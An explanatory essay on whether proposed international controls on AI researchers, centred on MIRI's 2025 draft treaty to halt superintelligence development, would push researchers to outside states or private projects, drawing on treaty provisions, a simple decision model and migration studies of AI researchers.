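# Would controls on AI researchers drive them to countries or projects outside the rules?

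## What controls on AI researchers have been proposed, and whom would they cover?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt its development, for decades if necessary. They expect it to produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Others would give a single joint project a monopoly on frontier development. Either plan needs a regime, meaning an international agreement that restricts frontier AI development, together with the bodies that enforce it. The agreement binds participating states. Outside states are those that never joined or have left.

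Most of the measures in these plans concern computer hardware, but some plans also include researcher controls, which are rules that bind AI researchers as individuals. A government might make researchers register with an authority, limit their travel, or bar them from certain employers. One objection is that such rules would drive researchers away. They might go to an outside state or to a private project, which is AI development by a company or group that works outside the regime's supervision, at home or abroad. The seriousness of this objection depends on what the rules would require and whom they would cover, and the published proposals leave much of both open.

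### Why limit research as well as chips?

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. The draft starts with hardware because, according to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary*, software is much harder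 to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips pass through a handful of firms.

Limits on chips become less effective, however, if research continues, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, the processing power used in training. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate by Ho and others (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes C FLOP today would take C/3ᵗ FLOP after t years.

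The draft's own figures show how algorithmic progress would weaken a chip limit. The largest cluster that could stay outside monitoring, 16 H100s, needs about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about a hundred weeks to perform 10²⁴. After one year of unhindered algorithmic progress, that cluster could reach the same capability as the 10²⁴ run in 33 weeks. After two years it would need 11 weeks, and after a little over four years it would need only one, by which time nobody would have to report the run. Progress may be much faster. In December 2025 MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and at that rate the four years would shrink to less than fourteen months.

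Progress also comes in sudden jumps that averages don't show. Ho and others estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regime might get little warning of the next such advance. A different approach to AI might need so few chips that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

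Inspectors could catch only some of the research itself by watching chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding by his colleague Peter Barnett that around half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Until then, inspectors who want to know what those researchers are doing have to pay attention to the people as well as the chips.

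### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Article VIII marks off four kinds of restricted research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would bring models significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute they need;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for slipping under the compute thresholds;
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

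Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal, and the draft encourages it.

Scher and colleagues propose a Research Controls division, with a representative from each participating state, that would sort restricted research into two classes and update the classification as the field changes. Controlled research could continue, but the state where it happens would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Banned research would have to stop, and each state would have to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing it. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the regime's technical body could change which research is restricted immediately, for thirty days, before the governing council had to approve the change. Researchers deciding whether to stay in a participating state would therefore have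 to consider that the rules might be different the next year.

The fourth paragraph of Article VIII matters most for anyone considering a move. It bars participating states from assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, or helping people to collaborate. The drafters wanted each state to answer for its own part in an operation split across countries, such as a company in one country hiring an employee in a second who operates chips in a third.

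As drafted, the duty falls on states. In a later post about countries that stay out of the agreement, MIRI reads it more broadly, as an obligation that follows people and organisations abroad, so that those from a participating state could not lawfully help banned research anywhere. The treaty text alone does not go quite that far. It obliges a state to stop banned work within its jurisdiction, and whether a citizen who has settled in an outside state still falls under that jurisdiction depends on national law. To hold a researcher abroad to the duty, her home state would have to pass a law that applies to its citizens overseas and then gain custody of her to enforce it.

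### How the regime would watch researchers

Under Article IX, each participating state would create or empower an agency that knows the researchers working near restricted topics and tells them where the boundaries are. The agency would also penalise violations and run a secure channel for people who find a restricted result by accident. The draft sets no scale for the penalties, which need only be proportionate and strong enough to deter. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and in a footnote they suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity.

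The proposed controls also include international checks. The United States and China would interview researchers, and the researcher's home state could sit in to guard against misconduct. The Research Controls division would monitor researchers' employment status. American and Chinese auditors would work inside selected organisations, such as former AI labs or projects whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. The article lists all of these as mechanisms that the division "could" adopt and leaves room for others.

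The interviews and employment monitoring would apply to anyone who previously worked on a restricted topic or now works in an adjacent area. An engineer who worked on a restricted topic at a frontier lab, left years ago and now writes farm-management software would still be covered.

The draft lacks two familiar controls, a formal registration duty and a general exit ban. A registration duty would require researchers to list themselves with an authority and report their work or employer. The draft has no such rule, although an agency would probably need a list of researchers to follow their employment. Without an exit ban, a researcher in a participating state could resign and fly to an outside state without asking anyone, whereas China already requires some AI specialists to get official permission to travel abroad. Article XII does include visa bans, but as a way to press states or other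 actors that are moving towards ASI, to be tried before sabotage or force.

The draft's provisions that deal directly with individuals who cross borders mostly help them do so. Article X protects whistleblowers, including employees, contractors, researchers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with family members at risk. States would have to prevent anyone from dismissing, blacklisting, prosecuting or imprisoning them, cancelling their visas or restricting their movement. Non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. Participating states would offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with safe-conduct travel documents and secure transit. Because the article also covers reports of "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction", a researcher who had joined a project in an outside state could apparently use the same protections to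 come back. Scher and colleagues hesitate over cash rewards, which might look like paying citizens to defect. Scher is less hesitant in his 2026 paper, where he offers as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The later post is tougher on travel. MIRI argues that frontier researchers are so few that even a handful relocating could disproportionately help an outside state's programme. It says people who do banned work should therefore know that they risk arrest, even if they have moved to an outside state to do it. The post also says that researchers with sensitive industry knowledge "should be discouraged from traveling to rogue states", and that the US government already discourages such travel by employees of important scientific research offices. MIRI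 also proposes funding safer research jobs for former AI developers. The post does not specify what discouragement would involve, which could range from a security briefing to a threat to someone's career.

### Looser and tighter versions

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier treaty text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its monitoring extends to researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November draft omits "and whereabouts". An authority that tracks whereabouts can see a researcher leave but has no power to stop her.

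The earlier text would also have covered more people. It restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The November version restricts only work that would materially advance towards ASI or undermine verification. It also has the United States and China interview researchers, a job the earlier text gave to an international agency. That change would matter to a scientist from a third country, or to a Chinese scientist facing an American interviewer.

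Scher's 2026 paper comes closest to proposing registration. He suggests that an agreement would probably require high-risk organisations and individuals to declare themselves to the authorities and accept monitoring. People would count as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles banned research, or if they have the expertise and resources to do banned research. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Under some of these, researchers might have to file their plans before starting a controlled project and submit the results before publishing them. Their work devices might carry monitoring software overseen by inspectors, and they might have to work in secure rooms without their personal phones. Investigators could question them, perhaps with a polygraph, and run sting operations to find those willing to join a covert project.

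None of the 28 limits travel. Scher presents them as candidates for further study, says some may prove undesirable, and warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is also the first-named author of the November draft and bases his catalogue on it. The book's treaty comes from the same institute, so these texts offer stricter or looser versions of the same ideas rather than independent proposals.

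### How many people?

Scher and colleagues give a range of estimates for how many people the November draft would cover, from a small core to almost anyone who can program an AI model.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, plus one lab head's figure of "sub-150" |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, adjusted upwards |
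| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No calculation shown |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff numbers at ten firms, 896,000 in total |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face (8 million), students of a popular online course (4.8 million) and similar counts |

The figure of 5,000 is based on counts of credited contributors. OpenAI credited 470 people for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. Three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, add 199, 177 and 168. The total is 2,708, which Scher and colleagues nearly double to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that do not publish enough detail to count. The result is a reasonable but rough guess. Google's list is almost six times as long as DeepSeek's, and some of that gap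 may reflect how generously each company gives credit.

The "sub-150" figure is even less certain. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in a 2025 interview that there were fewer than 150 people he would rely on to build a frontier model if they were given a huge computing budget. That is one manager's view of how many people could lead such a project, which would also need people to work under them.

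Article IX includes past work and adjacent fields, so it would probably cover well over 5,000 people, and neither number measures its full legal reach. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers relevant to frontier AI. He adds that the count matters only while humans drive the research, and he expects AI systems to take over a large share of it within several years, perhaps before any agreement enters into force.

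Scher also guesses that criminalisation would cut the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is. If effort were proportional to headcount, a workforce of 5,000 would shrink to the equivalent of 50 to 500 people, about the size of the draft's critical core. It would matter a great deal whether those who remained were the core or stragglers, but that can't be determined from the estimate.

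### What counts as flight

A researcher's move to an outside state or a private project counts as flight only if it would not have happened without the controls. AI researchers changed employers and countries long before anyone drafted a treaty. Someone who would have taken a job in an outside state anyway, for the salary or to be near family, has not fled, even though her expertise ends up in the same place. A move between two participating states does not count either, unless the researcher joins a private project, because the rules apply in both states.

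A researcher who leaves AI for another occupation has not fled, and if the controls are meant to halt AI work, that is close to the intended result. When a foreign student stays out of a participating state because of its visa rules, the state loses a future researcher, but nobody takes know-how out of it.

Departure figures alone cannot separate these groups. Suppose that 100 researchers a year moved from participating states to outside states before the controls, and 130 a year do so afterwards. The net increase is 30. But if fear of arrest kept 20 of the original 100 at home, then 50 of the 130 left because of the controls. The net increase is a better guide than the number who fled to the strength of projects in outside states, but it also matters who left, because five of Luan's 150 could strengthen those projects more than fifty conference attendees.

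## Why might controls cause flight, and why might they not?

The argument that researcher controls would backfire has five premises:

- few people can advance frontier AI;
- controls would make those people's work or lives worse;
- some outside state or private project would take them;
- they could continue their research there;
- even a small number of them would make a difference.

If any of these claims is false, flight would probably be rare or do little harm. MIRI, which wants a halt, and critics of a halt both accept much of the argument but draw opposite conclusions.

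### What each side expects

MIRI's post on outside states describes several ways they could damage a regime. An outside state might race for ASI itself. Research there could reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. Participating states might move secret work there, and companies with no compliance costs could undercut their rivals at home, which would then lobby against joining. Monitoring even a harmless outside state takes resources. MIRI says talent flight would make all of these problems worse. But it is worried about researchers who can relocate unimpeded, so it treats flight as a reason for controls. It relies on the threat of arrest and on keeping chips out of outside states, and it argues that funded jobs in safer research would make former AI developers more expensive for those states to hire.

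Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, used the prospect of flight to argue against a pause. She assumed that one or more Western countries would pause while others carried on. She predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would then join labs headquartered elsewhere, and that remote work might let them do so without moving. Illegal labs inside the pausing countries would use hardware abroad to avoid detection. Governments that had not paused would encourage investment and research to get ahead while they could. Belrose said that at least some of these predictions were likely to be wrong, and she did not estimate how many people would go.

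One reader who replied to Belrose on the forum LessWrong thought the crux was whether other countries would join a pause. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a pause as a stop-gap on the way to stronger international regulation. Belrose answered that nobody could assume a pause would lead to such regulation, and asked whether one that didn't would be worse than no pause. She would also oppose a global pause, even if no researchers moved, because she fears that the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

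The two sides hold fairly similar views on a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think the next developer would probably need a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. Their proposal therefore depends on a coalition broad enough to leave researchers with few places to go.

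More recent versions of Belrose's worry concern other restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if governments restrict access to AI models and offer no supervised alternative, demand will move to offshore providers and illicit supply chains, where regulators can see less of it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists the objection that a moratorium on digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own, might push the research underground, where safety standards would be lower. Both describe a plausible mechanism, but neither measures how many people would move.

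### Scarce people, and what they would lose

If few people can advance frontier AI, they are easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues think governments could track a significant fraction of the top researchers.

A more serious objection to the scarcity premise is that it may soon be out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that companies are racing to automate AI research. Once AI systems are good enough at it, Scher writes, a project will need only compute. An outside state would then gain more from a shipment of chips and a stolen copy of a capable model than from a defecting scientist. Flight would matter less, but anyone trying to enforce a halt would still have to keep chips and models from reaching such states.

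The claim that controls would make researchers' lives worse is plausible for those who lose their careers, but much of that loss would come from the rest of the regime. Limits on chips alone would still close most jobs in frontier training, because nobody could legally run the large experiments. Some of the people who lost those jobs would look abroad, and dropping the controls on researchers would not bring them back. Belrose's prediction is about a pause as a whole, so we can't use it to estimate how many more people would leave because of registration or travel limits.

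Many researchers may also put up with the rules. Scher and colleagues believe that most want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and Scher expects banned research to carry a stigma as well as legal penalties. Some researchers already fear ASI and might welcome a halt that also bound their competitors. I find this persuasive about the typical researcher, but if even a few departures would matter, we also need to know what the researchers most likely to leave would do.

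### Somewhere to go, and something to work with

Belrose expects a pause to create willing hosts, because each country outside it would have more to gain from its own AI programme. Well-funded labs already exist outside the United States and China, such as the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs. David Bellamy, a research scientist there, told NPR in September 2026 that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). He put the institute's model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bellamy was not talking about recruitment, and the Emirates might well join a regime. But a lab trailing the leaders would have a commercial reason to hire people they had to let go.

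The main reply is that a government that understood the danger would not want researchers who fled controls. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says people who expect nations to defy a ban imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Leaders who thought ASI meant certain death would have no reason to build it. If some were not convinced, an alliance of major powers could warn that it would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to its own survival, and could use force if necessary.

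This reply depends on what leaders come to believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to compare a state's payoffs from racing and from a moratorium. It finds that a moratorium is possible when the cost of an uncontrolled ASI exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy, but judges the scope for one to be limited at present. If the United States and China signed a treaty, their leaders would presumably have changed their minds, but a third country's might not have. A host could also take in researchers without announcing an ASI project. A dozen specialists on a university payroll, officially working on medical software, would be much harder to threaten than a large data centre.

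Whether researchers who left could continue their work depends mainly on chips. Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would leave hardware development alone, so chip performance per dollar would keep doubling every 2.5 years, rising 16-fold in ten. Much of that assumption would not hold under the MIRI draft, which restricts chip research, sets a presumption against selling chips to outside states, and has inspectors monitor the chips those states rent remotely. Chips already in those states would wear out. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress abroad might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years.

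The need for large experiments would also hold researchers back. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which found that the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic advances depends on the scale of training. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor covered in July 2026, proposes a temporary US-Chinese pause. In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a researcher without a large cluster could make only a small part of the progress she made before. But this is one commenter's figure, and how much compute limits frontier research is still in dispute.

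Outside states might also start with more hardware than would be ideal for the MIRI draft's plan. Most AI chips are in US data centres, but *The Closing Window* points out that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods for training across scattered sites. A 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and others, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, found 49 public cloud regions with the graphics processors used for AI in China and the United States combined, and 52 in the rest of the world. Regions vary in size, so the count is a poor guide to total computing power, but it does show that many governments have some of the hardware within their borders. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how competitive other countries could become as an open research question.

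Whether a few departures would matter depends on the secrets those researchers know and the work they could do. Scher estimates that if frontier labs stopped publishing and prevented leaks, outsiders would have to rely on open knowledge that is perhaps several months behind. A researcher who took the secrets with her might therefore save an outside project several months, but only once. In a halt that lasted decades, her ability to produce new ideas and train others would be worth more, though that would depend on how much compute she had and how many colleagues joined her.

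### One researcher's choice

A simple model shows why different controls could have very different effects. A researcher leaves if

O − M − P > S

where O is the value to her of work and life outside, M is the cost of moving, P is the expected penalty and S is the value of staying under the controls. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by how bad the punishment would be. All four include more than money: M, for example, covers the effect on her family.

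This example uses invented numbers to compare two researchers, whose lives before the controls each have a value of 100. Under the controls, one can no longer work in her field at all, and if she continued abroad she would face a 20% chance of a punishment that would lower that value by 100. The other only has to register, and would do the same permitted work at home or abroad.

| | Barred from the field | Registration only |
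|---|---|---|
| Value of staying before controls | 100 | 100 |
| Value of staying under controls (S) | 50 | 97 |
| Value of work and life outside (O) | 90 | 90 |
| Cost of moving (M) | 15 | 15 |
| Expected penalty (P) | 20 | 0 |
| Net value of leaving (O − M − P) | 55 | 75 |
| Decision | Leaves | Stays |

Neither researcher would have moved before the controls, when staying was worth 100 and leaving 75, so the barred researcher's departure counts as flight. She would stay if a funded job in safer research raised the value of staying from 50 to 60, or if a 30% chance of punishment cut the value of leaving to 45.

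Before the controls, either researcher would have needed an outside offer worth more than 115 to leave. Registration lowers that figure to 112, so it would drive out only people who were already close to leaving. The bar lowers it to 85, even with the penalty. The number of people who would leave depends on how many have offers between the old figure and the new one, which we cannot learn from the model.

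Controls can also keep people at home. Suppose a registered researcher has an offer worth 120 to do banned work abroad. Before the controls, leaving had a net value of 105, and she would have gone. With an expected penalty of 20, leaving is worth 85 and staying is worth 97, so she stays. Controls could therefore reduce departures if they combine a light burden at home with a credible penalty for banned work abroad.

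Working from home for a foreign lab would reduce M almost to zero, because Belrose's remote workers wouldn't have to emigrate. But P may rise, because they would remain within reach of their own country's police and so be easier to arrest than people who had emigrated.

### Who would leave, and when

The researchers who leave would tend to be those least worried about AI, because someone who thinks frontier AI could kill everyone will see little value in building it abroad. Someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy may see only a good job. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate over a pause, includes the same argument about companies, that those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey.

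Even modest differences in willingness to leave could greatly change who ends up outside the rules. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 800 worry about ASI and 200 do not. If 1% of the worried and 10% of the unworried leave, 20 of the 28 who go will be unworried. The unworried would make up 71% of the leavers, compared with a fifth of the original group.

A project staffed this way might take more risks, and its members might be less likely to report it. Scher and colleagues have high hopes for whistleblowers partly because people inside a secret project may be afraid of ASI. A regime can rely less on whistleblowers if the researchers who leave are mostly people without that fear.

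Not everyone who left would be reckless. Belrose argues that research on making AI safe is almost inseparable from research on making it more capable, and she expects a pause to put safety work under government approval. A safety researcher who needed powerful models for her experiments could lose her work too, and might move to continue her safety research. Without controls, many of the reckless researchers would have stayed at well-equipped labs at home, where they could have done more damage because they had more chips.

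People can also react to a rule before it exists. Suppose the registered researcher from the table expects a 60% chance that the authorities will later ban her field. Leaving now, before any penalty applies, is worth 75 to her. If she waits, she has a 40% chance of keeping her current life, worth 97, and a 60% chance of being barred, in which case her better option is to leave, worth 55. Waiting is then worth about 72 on average, so she leaves now, although registration alone would not have made her leave.

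She leaves early because she expects a penalty for leaving later. If she could still leave without a penalty after a ban, the worst outcome of waiting would be 75, the same as leaving now, and she would have no reason to hurry. An exit ban that governments discussed for a year before imposing could therefore cause departures during that year. Junior researchers might have a similar incentive, since a doctoral student who expected a successful paper to bring her under the controls could leave before publishing it.

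A do-not-assist duty could make leaving early less attractive if it also covered people who had already gone. The researcher would then face the same penalty of 20 if the ban came, or 12 on average. That would reduce the value of leaving now to 63 and make waiting the better choice. But this works only if she believes that the state she left could enforce the duty against her. A foreign national who had returned to her own country, outside the regime, might reasonably doubt it.

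Scher and colleagues want to introduce their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. They acknowledge that collecting chips in stages could give states more time to hide them. It would also give researchers more time to leave. The regime could ban a particular kind of research without warning, using its emergency power to change the list of restricted research. But researchers would know about the agreement itself in advance, because governments would first have to negotiate it and write it into national law.

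## What makes AI researchers stay in a country or leave it?

Most of the evidence on where AI researchers move, and why, concerns the United States and China, because more than two-thirds of the researchers who publish at the field's biggest conference now work in one of the two. This evidence comes from studies of immigration and national competition, done while frontier AI work was legal in both countries. It is therefore more useful for understanding what keeps researchers in a country than for predicting how a ban would affect them.

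### One hundred researchers, six years on

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace started with a list of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about one paper in five. The Paulson Institute had compiled the list for an earlier study. Of the 675, 100 had taken their first degree in China, a rough proxy for origin, and worked or studied at US institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions in other countries.

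That is a departure rate of a little over 2% a year, during a period of visa delays, criminal cases against Chinese-born scientists and pandemic travel bans. The travel bans may have lowered the rate, since they also made it harder to go home.

Many of the 87 researchers changed jobs without changing country. Forty-one now work for US companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Forty are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or hold postdoctoral posts. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, two took senior roles at technology giants, and five became professors at leading universities. Although only ten went, several of them are important to Chinese AI.

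The sample is small and selective. If the 100 were a random draw, sampling error alone would allow a true six-year departure rate of about 8 to 21%. Everyone in the sample had already reached an elite conference and found a place in the United States. It leaves out engineers who build models but don't publish, people who arrived after 2019, and Chinese students who might once have gone to America but stayed at home.

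### Stay rates among new graduates

In 2019 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, studied the careers of 2,000 people with recent AI doctorates from US universities. Around 90% of the international graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The share who stayed was above 90% for graduates from China, India, Iran and Taiwan but only about 75% for Europeans, perhaps because Europeans had better options at home. Most of those who left went to US allies and partners, such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and fewer than one in five went to China.

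The Chinese figure has probably fallen since. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a brief from a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, puts the five-year stay rate of Chinese nationals with US doctorates at about 83% as of 2023, down from more than 90% in the early 2000s. These figures cover all of science and engineering, so the rate for AI may differ.

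Estimates for longer periods differ. In a 2022 study, CSET found that 77% of the international students who earned US doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the US in February 2017. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched dissertations to later publications to find graduates who had begun publishing from abroad. About 10% of all graduates had left within five years and 25% within fifteen. Among those whose dissertations were related to AI, between 20 and 30% had left within fifteen years.

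Those percentages include American graduates, who seldom emigrate. The fifteen-year departure rate is about half the foreign share of each graduating class, so if every leaver were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates would have left. Some leavers are US citizens, so the true proportion is lower, but it could still be well above the 23% that CSET's figure implies.

Both methods are biased. CSET relied on a government survey that samples only around a tenth of graduates and gets fewer replies from those abroad, so it probably overstates how many stay. Its group also included people only two years out of university. Shvadron and colleagues followed only graduates with at least five publications, which excludes many who joined a company and stopped publishing. If those people are more likely to remain in the United States, the publication data overstate departures. Neither method can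 reliably track researchers who join secretive frontier labs, the people regulators would most want to know about.

### Researchers who never went abroad

Researchers trained in China now have less reason to leave. China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026). In 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors based in China (2,152) than in the United States (1,810).

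The Economist also traced the education of almost 4,000 researchers who wrote a random sample of 600 of those papers. Half had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. Of those with Chinese first degrees, 68% had stayed in China, up from roughly a third in 2019 and 58% in 2022. The share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

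The rise in returns is compatible with the 87 who stayed in America, because the two figures describe different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who already had a foothold in the United States by 2019, while The Economist drew a new sample of authors that included recent graduates of universities anywhere outside China. The conference data are also skewed towards researchers in China, because academics there often need NeurIPS papers for promotion, while many leading researchers in America work in labs that publish little. A Chinese graduate of an American university may therefore be missing from the data after joining OpenAI, but would still be counted after joining Tsinghua University in Beijing. The 28% is probably too high, though the decline in the five-year stay rate suggests that the trend is real.

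DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled its American rivals in January 2025, shows what researchers trained at home can do. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had done so, so experience abroad may have mattered more in the core team.

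Zegart and Johnston also conclude that America fails to keep the researchers it trains. Eighty of the authors had a US affiliation at some point, and most of them now work in China. Of all the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. But most people on a list of a Chinese company's authors will work in China, and someone who took a doctorate at Stanford and stayed at Google would be very unlikely to appear on it. The 70.3% therefore doesn't measure how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to go home. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is a better guide because it began with people working in America.

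The 145 who never left are evidence that a state with enough good universities can staff a lab near the frontier without persuading anyone to defect. If both the United States and China joined a regime, few of the remaining states could do that. In The Economist's count, South Korea came third with 244 lead authors, followed by Britain with 230 and Germany with 210. All the countries outside the top two had about 1,800 between them. Most would start with fewer trained people than China did, so they would have more use for researchers from abroad.

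### What researchers say about moving

In the autumn of 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked researchers with papers at NeurIPS or a similar conference which factors mattered when they thought about working in another country (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 completed the survey.

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
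| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations in the destination country | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to immigrate | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they lived | 24% |

Respondents could choose as many factors as they liked, so although 91% chose "professional opportunities", we don't know how many would put them first. That category could also include pay, compute, colleagues and freedom to choose one's projects, which the survey did not offer as separate options. The last row is hard to interpret too, since citizens have no immigration difficulties at home.

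People's answers about whether they might move are a poor guide to whether they will. In the same survey, 63% of the researchers in the United States named at least one country to which they had a greater than 25% chance of moving within three years. If those estimates had been accurate, at least 16% would have left by 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 13% of their group had left after six years, though Chinese-born researchers had more reason than most to consider leaving. The pandemic explains some of the difference, but people probably also overestimate how likely they are to move. The same caution applies to a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, reported in AAU's *Scientific Talent in America*, in which more than 75% of roughly 1,600 researchers said they were considering leaving the United States. The poll covered every field of science and did not track whether anyone moved.

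For *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed 254 recent AI doctorates from top US programmes, 43 of whom worked abroad. Asked to explain in their own words why they had left, half of the 43 mentioned family, including a partner's career. Thirty-five percent mentioned an attractive research opportunity elsewhere, 23% immigration problems and 15% poor opportunities in the United States. When given a list of factors instead, 60% rated job opportunities abroad as extremely relevant, 57% family obligations and 33% the US immigration system. Jobs and family are effectively tied, because a three-point gap among 43 people is a single person.

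Researchers who stayed in the United States put more weight on interesting technical problems and room to grow, while those who left more often considered family and friends. Both groups cared about location and pursuing their own research interests.

More recent accounts come mainly from interviews. *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* (Nikkei Asia, 2025) quotes a Chinese student at Princeton, who was considering a job at ByteDance, as saying "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." The student had heard a rumour that researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues, and said that if it was true, it made more sense to join a Chinese company straight away. The early-career returnees who spoke to The Economist cited a strong job market, interesting work and being near family, which they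 thought made up for long hours and fierce competition.

### Which motives matter most

The chance to do good work, with some freedom to choose it, matters most. It ranked first by a wide margin in Zwetsloot and colleagues' survey and tied for first among people who had left, and interviewees drawn to China talked about it. Family comes next. When people imagined a move, fewer named family than lifestyle or politics, but among those who had moved, family counted as much as a job.

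Colleagues are probably also among the main reasons researchers stay or leave, though their influence is difficult to separate from that of the work. Researchers in a related CSET survey rated colleagues among the most important features of a job. Hiring records also suggest that colleagues matter. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the top tenth of firms received 73% of AI workers who changed employers in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. It also estimated that a US firm that had already hired twice as many AI workers as a rival would attract about 2.07 times as many new ones. The figure was about 2.4 in Southeast Asia, while for other kinds of work it was slightly below two in every region.

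This might mean that talent attracts talent, which would make it hard for a new lab in a country outside the rules to recruit. But firms that have hired many people also tend to have more money and better equipment, and the study covers moves within regions, not between them. A newcomer is also not shut out permanently, because the leading firms change more often in AI than in other work. In an average year, about 27% of the most central AI employers in the United States dropped out of the top group, compared with under 10% for other work.

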